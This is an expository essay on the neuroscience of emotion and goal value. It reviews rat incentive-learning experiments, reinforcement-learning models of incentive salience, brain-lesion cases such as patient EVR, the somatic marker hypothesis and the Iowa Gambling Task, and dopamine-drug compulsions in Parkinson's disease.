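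A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas supports this explanation. In simplified form, one group of rats pressed a lever for salt water and received plain water for free, while another group pressed for plain water and received salt water for free. When the researchers made the rats crave sodium, both groups increased their pressing by the same amount. If the rats had been pursuing salt as a goal, the group whose lever had produced it should have pressed more than the other. The craving seems to have made the rats generally excited in a place they associated with salt, and the lever was the obvious thing to act on.

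Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, proposes another explanation in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. He thinks bodily states affect the value of things that are about to happen, and that a few seconds' delay or a few extra steps are enough to weaken the effect. In the salt experiment, the salt arrived as soon as the metal lever retracted, eight seconds after the lever had appeared, whereas rats that pressed for a drink still had to walk to the dispenser and open a flap. In an early experiment by Balleine, rats that had become full pressed the food lever as eagerly as before but seldom opened the flap to the food.

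Dickinson had a similar experience, which Byrnes retells. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine that evening and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He felt sick only when he got close enough to see the fruit, and gagged when he put it in his mouth. His body had already learned to reject watermelon, but his goal of eating some did not change until he tried it.

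Byrnes also suggests that the rats may have had some experience of needing salt. Their ordinary feed contained only a little, and they may occasionally have run slightly short, so they could have generalised from those occasions. He does not think this is the most likely explanation, but nobody has ruled it out.

Whichever account is right, a change in someone's emotional or bodily state should affect nearby temptations faster than distant goals. A frightened woman may avoid a dark street immediately but still plan to start her business, until she has imagined or experienced enough of it while afraid to learn that it no longer appeals to her. Experiments that change people's mood for only ten minutes could therefore miss much of the effect on their goals. The comparison with rats is limited, though, because people can learn what an outcome is like from someone else's description. A person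 who has never been short of salt can still understand why it would be worth finding.

### How learning and bodily state combine

In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn a value function by temporal-difference learning. Each time it moves from one situation to another, it works out how far its estimate was off:

error = reward + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation

It then corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error:

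corrected value of the old situation = previous estimate + α × error

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how fast the agent learns. Suppose a rat hears a tone that it values at 2, and then reaches a food dish that it values at 6. It hasn't eaten yet, so the reward is 0. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, and the value of the tone rises to 2 + 0.1 × 3.4 = 2.34. The tone gains value because it leads to the dish. If this keeps happening and the dish keeps its value, the value of the tone will approach 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

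According to an influential theory, neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine signal this error to the rest of the brain. As an animal learns that a cue predicts a reward, these neurons' response shifts from the reward to the cue, so their activity is a poor measure of how good the reward is. *A ventral tegmental area GABAergic projection to the ventral pallidum regulates value-based decision making in mice* (2026) reports another pathway, from the same part of the midbrain to the ventral pallidum, whose activity kept tracking the reward's value even after long training.

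Temporal-difference learning could explain why a salt cue becomes attractive after a sodium-deprived rat has tasted salt a few times. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that the taste of salt normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons, but after sodium loss it produced larger peaks than sugar did. A few positive prediction errors of that size would soon raise the cue's learned value. But temporal-difference learning can't explain why some rats approached the cue before tasting salt in the deprived state, when its learned value was still negative.

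Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, therefore added a factor κ (kappa) for the current state of the body. The learned value stays in memory unchanged, and κ adjusts it at the moment the animal meets the cue. In simplified form, the model has two versions:

pull of the cue = κ × learned value

pull of the cue = learned value + log κ

When the body is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and neither version changes the cue's learned value. The multiplying version suits cases where a cue becomes more or less attractive, such as a food cue during hunger, but it fails for salt. In one illustration, the learned value is −1.3 and κ is 5. Multiplying them gives −6.5, so the rat would find the cue even more repellent. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, to the learned value gives roughly 0.3, so the cue becomes mildly attractive.

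Each appetite has its own κ, so a need can change how an animal ranks different things. Suppose a sugar cue has a learned value of 1.3, which the need for sodium doesn't affect. At κ = 5, the salt cue has a value of 0.3, so it is still less attractive than the sugar cue. It overtakes the sugar cue once κ passes about 13.5. In Tindell and colleagues' recordings, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, which would correspond to a κ of roughly 13.5 or more.

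This is a simple example of the hypothesis about emotions and goals, since a change of state reverses a ranking while everything the animal has learned stays the same. But the model describes how strongly cues attract the animal, and Zhang and colleagues expect separate systems to handle habits and deliberate planning. They also had no independent way to measure κ and used whichever of the model's two versions suited each case. The model therefore shows how bodily state and learning could combine, but it can't predict how strongly.

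Two experiments that interfered with the ventral pallidum suggest that it influences behavior as well as registering value. *Optogenetic Inhibition of Ventral Pallidum Neurons Impairs Context-Driven Salt Seeking* (Chang, Smedley and colleagues, 2017) reports that silencing its neurons with light made sodium-deprived rats worse at seeking salt. In the other experiment, rats chose between water and sugar water, and stimulating these neurons when a reward arrived could reverse their preference.

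### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting a reward, the pull towards it, from liking it, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but Berridge and Robinson argue in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* that they depend on different brain systems. Wanting involves large, robust systems that use dopamine, while liking involves smaller, more fragile ones that don't depend on it. *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) describes "hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre in the ventral pallidum and a neighbouring region, where the brain's own opioids increase the pleasure of a taste.

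Researchers have removed wanting while leaving liking in place. In 1989 Berridge and colleagues destroyed most of the dopamine neurons in rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they still licked their lips at sugar as much as normal rats did.

Researchers have also increased wanting without increasing liking. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that learned to expect a first cue, then a second cue, then sugar. The first cue gave the most information about what was coming, the second made the rats poke their noses into the sugar dish, and the sugar gave the pleasure. Repeated doses of amphetamine, which affects dopamine, mainly increased the ventral pallidum's response to the second cue. So the drug seems to have increased the rats' wanting of the sugar rather than their enjoyment or expectation of it.

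Something similar may happen in people. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value*, a meta-analysis of brain imaging studies, notes that sweets and pictures of cigarettes can lead people to consume more even after they have had enough. This is weaker evidence than the rat experiments, because a person who keeps eating sweets may still enjoy them a little.

On Burton and Balleine's account, liking teaches an animal how much a goal is worth, while wanting is a response to a cue. But Wassum and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events*, found that even liking a goal and valuing it can change separately. They let rats taste sugar water when the rats were hungrier than before, which normally makes them both like it more and work harder for it. Blocking opioids in the pleasure hotspots prevented the increase in liking, but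 the rats still worked harder. Blocking opioids in part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, prevented the increase in work but not the increase in liking.

This result challenges the simplest version of the idea that goals get their value from felt pleasure, because a rat can learn that sugar water has become more valuable without showing any more pleasure in it. Defenders of the idea could reply that lip-licking measures only one part of the feeling, or that the amygdala supplies an emotional response other than pleasure. But each reply makes it harder to say what the feeling is apart from its effect on value.

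### One scale for different goods

A woman deciding whether to visit her father or finish her work has to compare two very different things. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this by converting the value of each option to a common scale, mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

The best-known evidence comes from monkeys choosing between juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) varied the amounts on offer to find out, for example, how many drops of apple juice a monkey would accept in place of one drop of grape. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fired according to the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice it was. In people, Chib and colleagues (2009) found that activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the value participants placed on snacks, trinkets and gambles for money. Bartra,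 McGuire and Kable (2013) pooled 206 imaging studies and found that the same region responded to the value of both money and basic rewards such as food.

In *On Valence* (2023), the philosopher Peter Carruthers identifies this scale with valence. In his account, people imagine their options, respond to each with some degree of good or bad feeling, and generally choose the one that feels best overall. He prefers the term "common scale" to the more usual "common currency" because largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence. The brain can weigh a pleasure against a pain without recording them as positive and negative amounts of one quantity.

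A 2026 conference paper, *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, argues that the scale carries value and not valence. It cites evidence that much of the brain's response to how good or bad something is depends on the sense involved. For example, most of the activity associated with pleasant and unpleasant tastes does not occur for pleasant and unpleasant pictures. The activity common to all the senses falls largely in the regions that researchers associate with comparing options. On this view, scientists have treated the pleasantness of an experience and an abstract estimate of worth as the same thing. The feeling the woman associates with visiting her father might then be one input to her estimate of the visit's worth, along with her knowledge that he is ill. However, the paper only reinterprets existing studies, and overlapping activity could equally mean that feeling and value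 are the same thing.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not calculate a single value for each option. A person choosing between two flats can compare the rents, then the commutes, and stop when one flat is clearly ahead. If the brain works this way, activity that rises with an option's value might reflect something else that varies with value, such as how much attention the person gives the option.

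Brain imaging can't settle these disputes. A scanner measures changes in blood oxygen across small blocks of tissue, each containing a huge number of neurons. If the same block responds to both food and money, it might contain neurons that represent the value of both on one scale, or separate groups of neurons for each. Even if activity matched value perfectly, we wouldn't know whether it determines the choice, results from it, or accompanies a decision made elsewhere in the brain. People also tend to feel more confident when they choose something they value highly, so the activity could reflect confidence instead of value.

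To find out what a brain region does, researchers have to change its activity and observe the effect on behaviour. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) did this with an incentive learning task for mice. When the researchers suppressed the orbitofrontal cortex while mice tasted sugar in a new state of hunger, the mice still responded to the change in how good the sugar was, but they did not use what they had learned when they later worked for sugar. The experiment suggests that this region helps turn experience into the value of a goal, at least for food. Researchers cannot do the same to healthy people, so much of the human evidence comes from patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, whose injuries are seldom confined to one region.

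## What happens to people's goals when brain damage impairs emotion?

### Patient EVR

Surgeons removed a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes of a 35-year-old man known in the medical literature as EVR. He had been a successful accountant with a family. He went back to work after three months, but over the following years he lost his savings, several jobs and two marriages. Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described him in a 1985 report, *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation*. Damasio later made him famous under the name Elliot.

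The damage covered the orbitofrontal cortex and the lower part of the inner surface of both frontal lobes, an area that includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. If these regions put different goods on a common scale of value, EVR's goals should have been disordered. His test scores showed no sign of a problem. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, report that two years after the operation he had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance IQ of 108 and a memory score of 140, on scales where the average is 100. He also did very well on a card-sorting test that often reveals frontal damage. One assessment attributed his problems to emotional adjustment and recommended psychotherapy.

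After his operation, EVR agonised over small choices but made large decisions readily, and badly. Popular retellings are not quite right that the operation took away his emotions, or that it left him rational but unable to decide anything. Sutskever's comparison of emotions to a value function draws on a case like this. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, quote the 1985 report on how EVR would compare restaurants by their menus, seating plans and management, drive to each one to see how busy it was, and still not choose. Yet he left his job to go into business with a former colleague whom the firm had fired. After his first wife left him, he married again, divorced, and then considered marrying a woman 14 years older, who he hoped would back a scheme to drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home.

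EVR's loss of emotion was partial too. Loring and Meador describe his manners and temper as appropriate, while Linquist and Bartol cite Damasio's 1994 book, *Descartes' Error*, for EVR's "general lack of feeling". In an experiment that Damasio and colleagues published in 1990, patients with similar damage looked at pictures of things such as car crashes and nudes. Their skin showed none of the usual sweating when they looked in silence, but they sweated as much as anyone else when they described the pictures aloud.

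EVR still had goals. He wanted money, a wife and a business of his own, and he followed world events. His everyday aims suffered more. Eslinger and Damasio wrote that nothing seemed to get him to wash, eat or go to work, as if he "forgot to remember" his short-term goals. He also refused to part with dead houseplants, six broken fans and bags of empty juice cans. He may have come to value them, or he may only have never got round to judging them worthless.

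In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him five tests of social reasoning. He thought of more solutions than healthy people to problems such as persuading a friend to watch a different television programme, foresaw more consequences, and judged moral dilemmas at a normal adult level. Linquist and Bartol conclude that he had no trouble generating and weighing options, but struggled either to notice when a decision was due or to act on it afterwards. If so, his valuations were intact, and his case is not evidence that emotions set the value of goals.

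This is a fair reading, but EVR was never asked how much he wanted anything. The tests covered only what someone could do, or what someone else ought to do. In one dilemma, he answered that a psychiatrist has a duty to treat any patient, which he could have known as a rule without caring about it.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio thought EVR had lost his somatic markers, which are bodily reactions, such as a tightening stomach, that experience attaches to certain outcomes. When a person considers an option that brings such an outcome to mind, the reaction returns and works as an alarm or an incentive. Most people would feel uneasy about investing their savings with a man who had just lost his job, perhaps before they knew why they felt uneasy. Damasio argued that the reaction can work without the person noticing it, and that the brain can also simulate it through an "as-if" loop,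 without the body reacting. On his account, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex links the outcome to the reaction, so a person with damage there could list the options but would have little to help them choose.

Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, separates two versions of this idea. In the general version, preferences consist of bodily states, and nobody can make a decision without them. In the specific version, bodily states help people anticipate the long-term results of their options. Leland and Grafman (2003), in *Experimental Tests of the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, take the hypothesis to mean that markers curb people's risk-seeking and impatience, which is close to the specific version.

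The general version bears directly on goals, since it implies that a person without bodily states would value nothing. The specific version is mostly about foresight. A man might want a comfortable old age as much as he ever did, yet feel no alarm at a purchase that puts it at risk. (The line between the two blurs in practice, because someone who never feels the pull of distant outcomes will behave as if he ranks them low.)

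EVR's case fits the specific version better. He had plenty of preferences, which is unexpected under the general version, although a defender can say that he still had some real or simulated bodily reactions. Colombetti thinks the evidence supports neither version adequately, and she doubts any result could refute the general one as it stands.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa wanted a laboratory test that their patient EVR would fail. In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994), they gave players $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and told them to make as much profit as they could. Every card won the player some money, and some cards also carried a penalty. The players did not know the payoffs, or that the game would stop after 100 cards.

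| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in every 10 cards | Net result per 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The 44 healthy players sampled all four decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. EVR and six patients with similar damage kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played as well as the healthy group. EVR played again a month later, the day after that, and six months later, but never improved.

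The patients did mind losing. After a heavy penalty, they avoided the deck for a while, as healthy players did, but they returned to it sooner. When the researchers reversed the game so that penalties came immediately and rewards came later, the penalties influenced the patients more than the rewards did. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, whether good or bad.

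That conclusion concerns foresight. Every player had the same goal of winning play money, so the game can't show whether the patients ranked their goals differently from other people. There is also a simpler explanation for their losses, which is that they may have had trouble reversing what they had already learned. The first few cards in decks A and B are good, so a player has to learn that these decks pay and then unlearn it. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2005 that when they rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played normally. The Iowa group replies that abandoning a response that used to be rewarded requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker.

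### Do bodily signals guide the choice?

Stronger support for the hypothesis came from measurements of skin conductance, which rises as people sweat and so tracks arousal. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes how Bechara's team tested seven patients and 12 healthy people. Skin conductance rose in both groups after a win or a loss. In the healthy players, it also began to rise before they chose a card, and it rose more when they were about to choose from a bad deck. The patients never developed this earlier response.

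In a further study in 1997, the researchers interrupted the game every few cards to ask players what they thought was going on. Before healthy players could say which decks were good, they began to prefer those decks and to sweat before choosing from the bad ones. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

The claim that people's bodies respond to the difference between good and bad decks before they consciously know it has not held up well. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that open questions such as "tell me all you know" miss much of what people know, so they asked 20 students detailed questions about each deck's gains, losses and likely net result. From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most students could identify one of the decks that had served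 them best so far. Students who chose well nearly always knew enough to explain their choices, and students generally knew the right strategy more reliably than they followed it.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that their theory never required players to be unaware of how the game works. Under the theory, emotional signals assist decisions whatever the person knows, and the best evidence for this is the patients who understood the game and still lost. This defence is reasonable, and those patients are the hardest result for critics to explain. But it leaves the theory very flexible, since the signal may be conscious or unconscious, and may come from the body or from a simulation of it.

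Dunn and colleagues judged that the theory needed more evidence to remain tenable. They objected that players can work out the payoffs, that the skin readings are open to several interpretations, and that few experiments had shown that bodily feedback improves play. On the second objection, the sweating may reflect how much is at stake. When Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the game in 2002 so that the good decks had the larger gains and losses, healthy players sweated more before choosing from the *good* decks. On the third, people with damaged spinal cords and people whose nerves no longer regulate heart rate and sweating properly have played the original game about as well as healthy people. A defender can appeal to the as-if loop, but that gives up most of what was distinctive about the body's role.

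A reanalysis by Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, further complicates the evidence. They point out that the theory is about what happens within one person from card to card, but most studies average each person's readings over the whole game and compare people. Someone who sweats more overall may just be paying more attention. They separated changes within each player from differences between players, using data from 49 healthy players. When a player's reading rose one standard deviation above that player's own average, the odds of choosing a *risky* deck went up by 14%. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either kind of deck, the probability would rise from 50% to about 53%. The effect seemed limited to roughly the first 30 cards, though the evidence that it faded was weak (p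 = 0.07).

Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues consider this compatible with the theory, because a bodily signal might mean different things at different stages of learning. But if the signal is a warning, it is odd that it came before risky choices. Skin conductance measures how aroused people are, not whether the feeling is good or bad, so the players may have been excited about decks that were still paying well. Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow tested another game, in which players pump up a balloon for points until they bank the points or it bursts. They found that bursts made people sweat, but that sweating did not predict what they did next. Jarrett (2017) notes in *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test* that nearly all the evidence for the theory had come from the Iowa game.

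### Unstable preferences

If the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps assign value, damage to it should disturb even simple preferences that involve no risk or learning. In *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in decision making*, Fellows and Farah (2007) asked 21 people with frontal damage and 19 healthy people to choose between pairs of things such as foods and colours. Patients with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves more often than the healthy group, for instance by choosing A over B and B over C, but then C over A. Patients with frontal damage elsewhere did not contradict themselves more often than the healthy group.

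A person could produce such a circle without having circular preferences. Suppose that a woman values a visit to her father at 1 point more than catching up on work, but that her sense of each option's value wavers from day to day. A standard formula gives

chance of choosing the visit = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s))

where *d* is the difference in value and *s* is the amount of wavering. With *d* at 1 and *s* at 0.5 she visits her father on 88% of free Saturdays. If an injury raises *s* to 2, she visits him on 62% of them. She still ranks the visit first, but her choices have become much less reliable, and with three or more options they would sometimes go in circles.

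In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making* (2022), Linda Yu, Jason Dana and Joseph Kable had patients with this damage choose repeatedly among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The patients reversed their choices more often than other people, but every patient's choices fit a consistent underlying order of preference.

The comparison doesn't show whether the injury changed the order, since nobody had recorded it beforehand. But it suggests that the damage makes value noisier without abolishing it. That fits the older case of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron bar through his frontal lobes in 1848. His doctor, John Harlow, wrote that Gage would devise many plans and then abandon each for another that looked more feasible.

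### Patients who stop starting things

Damage to the basal ganglia can cause a more drastic loss of goals. These structures deep in the brain, which include the ventral pallidum, help to start and select actions. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane et al., 1984) describes three patients with such damage, one of whom had fallen into a coma after a wasp sting. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain, mainly in the globus pallidus. The patients could move and their intellect was normal, but when left alone they might do nothing for long periods, apparently without being bored. When someone prompted them, they could act almost normally. The man who had been stung described a blank in his mind. Patrick Verstichel and Pascale Larrouy describe another patient, Mr M., who could swim but nearly drowned in his own pool because he lost the drive to keep swimming.

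These people may still have registered the value of a reward, even when it didn't make them try harder. In *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), Liane Schmidt and colleagues asked 13 patients with this condition to squeeze a handgrip. In one task the patients followed instructions about how hard to squeeze, and in the other they could win different sums of money by squeezing harder. They followed the instructions as well as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease did, and their skin responded to the sums of money much as that group's did. But they squeezed no harder for a large sum than for a small one.

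So the patients apparently registered that more money was at stake, and even reacted to it emotionally, but this did not affect how hard they tried. They resemble the rats that still enjoyed sugar but would not eat after losing their dopamine neurons. If skin conductance is a fair measure of emotional response, the patients' behavior is evidence against the idea that such a response is enough to make someone pursue a goal. These patients look like an extreme case of a mood that makes every goal less motivating, which can stop a person from acting without changing how they rank their goals. Drugs that act on dopamine restored some sensitivity to reward in one man with this kind of damage, and he became more motivated and sociable.

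Damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes can have similar effects. Loring and Meador describe patients who hardly speak or move, show little or no emotion, and eat only if someone feeds them. In 1983, Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen reported on a woman who fell into such a state after a stroke and later recovered. She said that her mind had been empty and that nothing had mattered. Her account is some of the most direct testimony for the idea that goals lose their value along with emotion, but it is one person's memory of a time when her thinking may also have been badly impaired.

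The case of a patient called PG comes closer to showing a change in what someone wants. Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues report in *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage* that after a brain infection destroyed much of her prefrontal cortex, eating and playing games were the only things she did on her own initiative. Her urge to eat had grown stronger. The hypothesis predicts this sort of reordering, with some drives persisting while others fade. But the infection had also damaged her temporal lobes, which matter for memory and for knowing what things are, so she may have dropped her other goals for reasons that had little to do with emotion.

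### Pain that doesn't matter

Avoiding pain is one of people's most basic goals. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who felt pain but did not seem to mind it, a condition they called pain asymbolia. In *Asymbolia for pain*, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues (1988) examined six patients, five of whom had had strokes. The patients had no basic loss of sensation, but they didn't pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body and showed little or no distress. They also seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. All six had damage to the insula, a fold of cortex that receives signals about the state of the body.

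A natural interpretation of these cases is that pain has two parts, a sensation and an unpleasant feeling, and that the sensation alone gives nobody a reason to avoid anything. If so, they are good evidence that value depends on affect. The philosopher Colin Klein argues for a different interpretation in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows*. He thinks pain doesn't bother these patients because they have stopped caring about the safety of their bodies. That would also explain why they failed to react to threatening gestures, which caused no pain. On Klein's interpretation, the unpleasantness of pain depends on the caring, which is closer to the view that emotions follow from goals. We can't tell from these cases which interpretation is right, because the patients lost the caring and the unpleasantness together.

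The insula's role is also uncertain. In 2016, Justin Feinstein and colleagues described a man who still found pain unpleasant after losing most of his insula on both sides, along with other regions that researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain.

Feinstein had earlier studied SM, a woman who hardly ever felt fear and had lost her amygdala on both sides to a rare disease. She told the researchers that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them, but when they took her to a pet shop, she held one for three minutes and asked 15 times to touch the larger, more dangerous ones. Her behaviour contradicted her stated preference in the way one would expect from a loss of fear. It is harder to say whether staying safe had become a less important goal for her, since she may not have believed she was in danger.

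### How much the injuries can show

Brain damage rarely impairs emotion alone. Fellows (2006) had 13 patients with ventromedial damage choose a flat to rent from a table of facts. They tended to read everything about one flat before moving to the next, while healthy people compared several flats on one feature at a time, such as rent. People who gather information differently may choose differently even if their feelings and desires haven't changed. Damaged tissue can also disturb the healthy tissue around it. Loring and Meador describe KM, who became violent and developed epilepsy after a skull fracture at 16. When he was 27, surgeons removed about a third of his frontal lobes. His IQ score rose from 83 to 94, his temper improved, and he later served in the army.

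Patients keep many of their goals, which is evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, but weaker evidence than it seems. EVR had 35 years to learn what he wanted before his brain was damaged. If people learn the value of outcomes through emotions, as a rat learns what a drink is worth by tasting it, then the values they have already learned could last long after their emotions are impaired. A better test would be someone who lost the brain systems needed for emotion before learning much.

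Loring and Meador describe two such people. One was a girl who was run over by a car at 15 months old, and the other was a boy who had a frontal tumour removed at three months. As a small child, the girl did not respond normally to punishment. Both grew up to steal, assault people and neglect their own children, and neither could keep a job. Unlike EVR, they could not give sensible answers to questions about social situations. The hypothesis predicts this if people need emotions to learn to value others' welfare, but the same outcome would be expected if the injuries had impaired social learning of every kind. Two people are far too few to distinguish between these explanations.

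These cases best support the first of the hypothesis's three claims, that estimates of value depend on affect, but they support only its weak version. People with ventromedial damage have blunted emotional reactions and less reliable preferences, but they can still say what they prefer and choose in a consistent order. The cases provide very little evidence about the evolutionary claim, because an injury can show which tissue matters but not whether people inherited its function. SM's case comes closest, since she lost one emotion and one kind of caution together. The cases of PG and the two people injured in infancy suggest that changing emotional systems changes which goals a person ranks highest, which is the third claim, but in all three the damage may have affected much more than emotion. Nobody had asked any of these patients to rank their goals before the injury, so their later choices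 can't be compared with an earlier ranking.

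## Do people's goals change when drugs, moods or illness change their emotions?

Because a patient can stop taking a drug and a depression may lift, researchers can sometimes compare what the same person wants before, during and after a change in emotion. They can't do this with brain injuries such as EVR's. A class of drugs for Parkinson's disease produces the clearest changes in goals, which can last for years. Psychologists also induce moods in the laboratory, but these last for minutes, and their effects on choice have been much harder to reproduce.

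### Compulsions that begin with a drug

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that make dopamine, which leaves people slow and stiff. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and with dopamine agonists such as pramipexole and ropinirole, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Some people who take an agonist start to gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex compulsively. Neurologists call these behaviours impulse control disorders. In 2005 Leann Dodd and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic described 11 patients who had become pathological gamblers on agonists, seven of them within three months of starting the drug or raising the dose.

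Case reports can't show how common the problem is. The largest survey, by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, covered 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada. Its interviewers asked about current behaviour, and a drug manufacturer supported the work, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. The medical news site MDedge reported these results:

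| Disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 17% | 7% |

Most of the people in the last column were taking levodopa, so the table doesn't show how untreated patients behave. Weintraub's group later gave a screening questionnaire to 168 newly diagnosed patients who hadn't started any Parkinson's drug and to 143 healthy people. Among the patients, 18.5% reported at least one impulsive or compulsive behaviour, compared with 20.3% of the healthy people, so the disease alone doesn't seem to produce the new goals. These percentages can't be compared with those in the table because the questionnaire picks up much milder behaviour than the interviews did.

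Later studies support the survey's result. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found an impulse control disorder in 15.4% of agonist users and 6.9% of other patients, among 470 people in Luxembourg. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2018) followed 411 French patients for an average of 3.3 years. It estimated that about 52% of agonist users would develop a disorder within five years, compared with about 12% of patients who never took an agonist. These five-year rates are higher than the survey's partly because they count everyone affected at any point in the period, and the 12% is imprecise because few patients had never taken an agonist. The risk rose with the dose and length of agonist treatment, but was not strongly linked to levodopa.

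The effect of dose is hard to explain if doctors simply prescribe agonists more often to people who would have taken up gambling anyway. So is the fact that people who take the same drugs for restless legs develop the same compulsions. Stopping the drug also helps. Corvol and colleagues saw the disorders fade gradually in patients who came off agonists, and about half of those patients had recovered after a year. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that most of these behaviours were more common in current users than in people who had quit. These patients weren't randomly assigned to stop, so some of the recovery may have come from other changes, such as families taking away credit cards. Stopping can also worsen movement and cause a withdrawal syndrome.

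The drug changes what people do, and stopping it often changes them back. It is less clear whether the drug changes what they *value*, and the name "impulse control disorder" suggests that it doesn't. A man might have wanted to gamble all his life and resisted until the drug weakened his restraint. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a study of 613 Spanish patients, gives this explanation some support, since affected patients were more likely than the others to have had an impulsive personality or a similar disorder before they fell ill.

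Drew, Muhammed and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine and reward hypersensitivity in Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorder*, tried to measure attraction to reward separately from the ability to resist it. A recorded voice offered people 0p, 10p or 50p for a fast eye movement, and a camera tracked how far their pupils widened in anticipation. In 26 patients with no history of impulse control disorder, the pupils responded less to money after a night without medication. In 23 patients with such a history, the response stayed strong with or without the drugs. This supports the idea that reward means more to these patients. But when both groups were on medication, their pupils responded alike, so sensitivity to reward can't be the whole reason only one group had the disorder. Pupils also respond to arousal, the same objection critics raised to skin conductance in the gambling task. One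 night is also a short withdrawal, given that Corvol's patients took months to recover.

Drew and colleagues also found signs of everyday apathy in most of the patients with a disorder. These patients were pursuing a few goals much harder while letting others go. A general increase in drive would have made them pursue every goal harder, so this pattern is closer to the reordering of goals that the hypothesis predicts, although apathy is common in Parkinson's disease anyway.

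*Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, a review, lists pleasure while acting on the impulse among the core features of these disorders. Some patients may still pursue things they don't enjoy, as one might expect because dopamine matters more for wanting than for liking.

Many patients disown the new goal. They hide their losses, feel ashamed, and are relieved when the urge goes. Others are glad of the change. Eugénie Lhommée and colleagues reported in 2014 that 11 of 76 patients awaiting brain surgery had become artistically creative while taking dopamine drugs, and only one remained so after the operation let doctors reduce the doses. Painting and gambling may well have come from the same change in the brain. The painters probably endorsed their new goal in large part because they kept their savings and their marriages.

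### What depression takes away

An episode of depression often lasts for months, and one of its two main symptoms is a loss of interest or pleasure in nearly everything. That people's goals lose their appeal during an emotional illness looks like good evidence for the hypothesis, but if the illness dulled every goal equally, people would still rank their goals in the same order.

Depressed people may not value their goals less. In a 2011 study, Joanne Dickson, Nicholas Moberly and Peter Kinderman asked depressed and never-depressed adults to list their personal goals. The depressed group did not list fewer goals or treat them as less important, but they were more pessimistic about achieving them. In this group, depression seems to have changed people's expectations more than how much they valued their goals. The study was small, though, and people may report a goal as important because they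 remember that it used to be. Depressed people can also still enjoy simple pleasures. In 2010 Gabriel Dichter and colleagues found that they rated sugar solutions about as pleasant as other people did.

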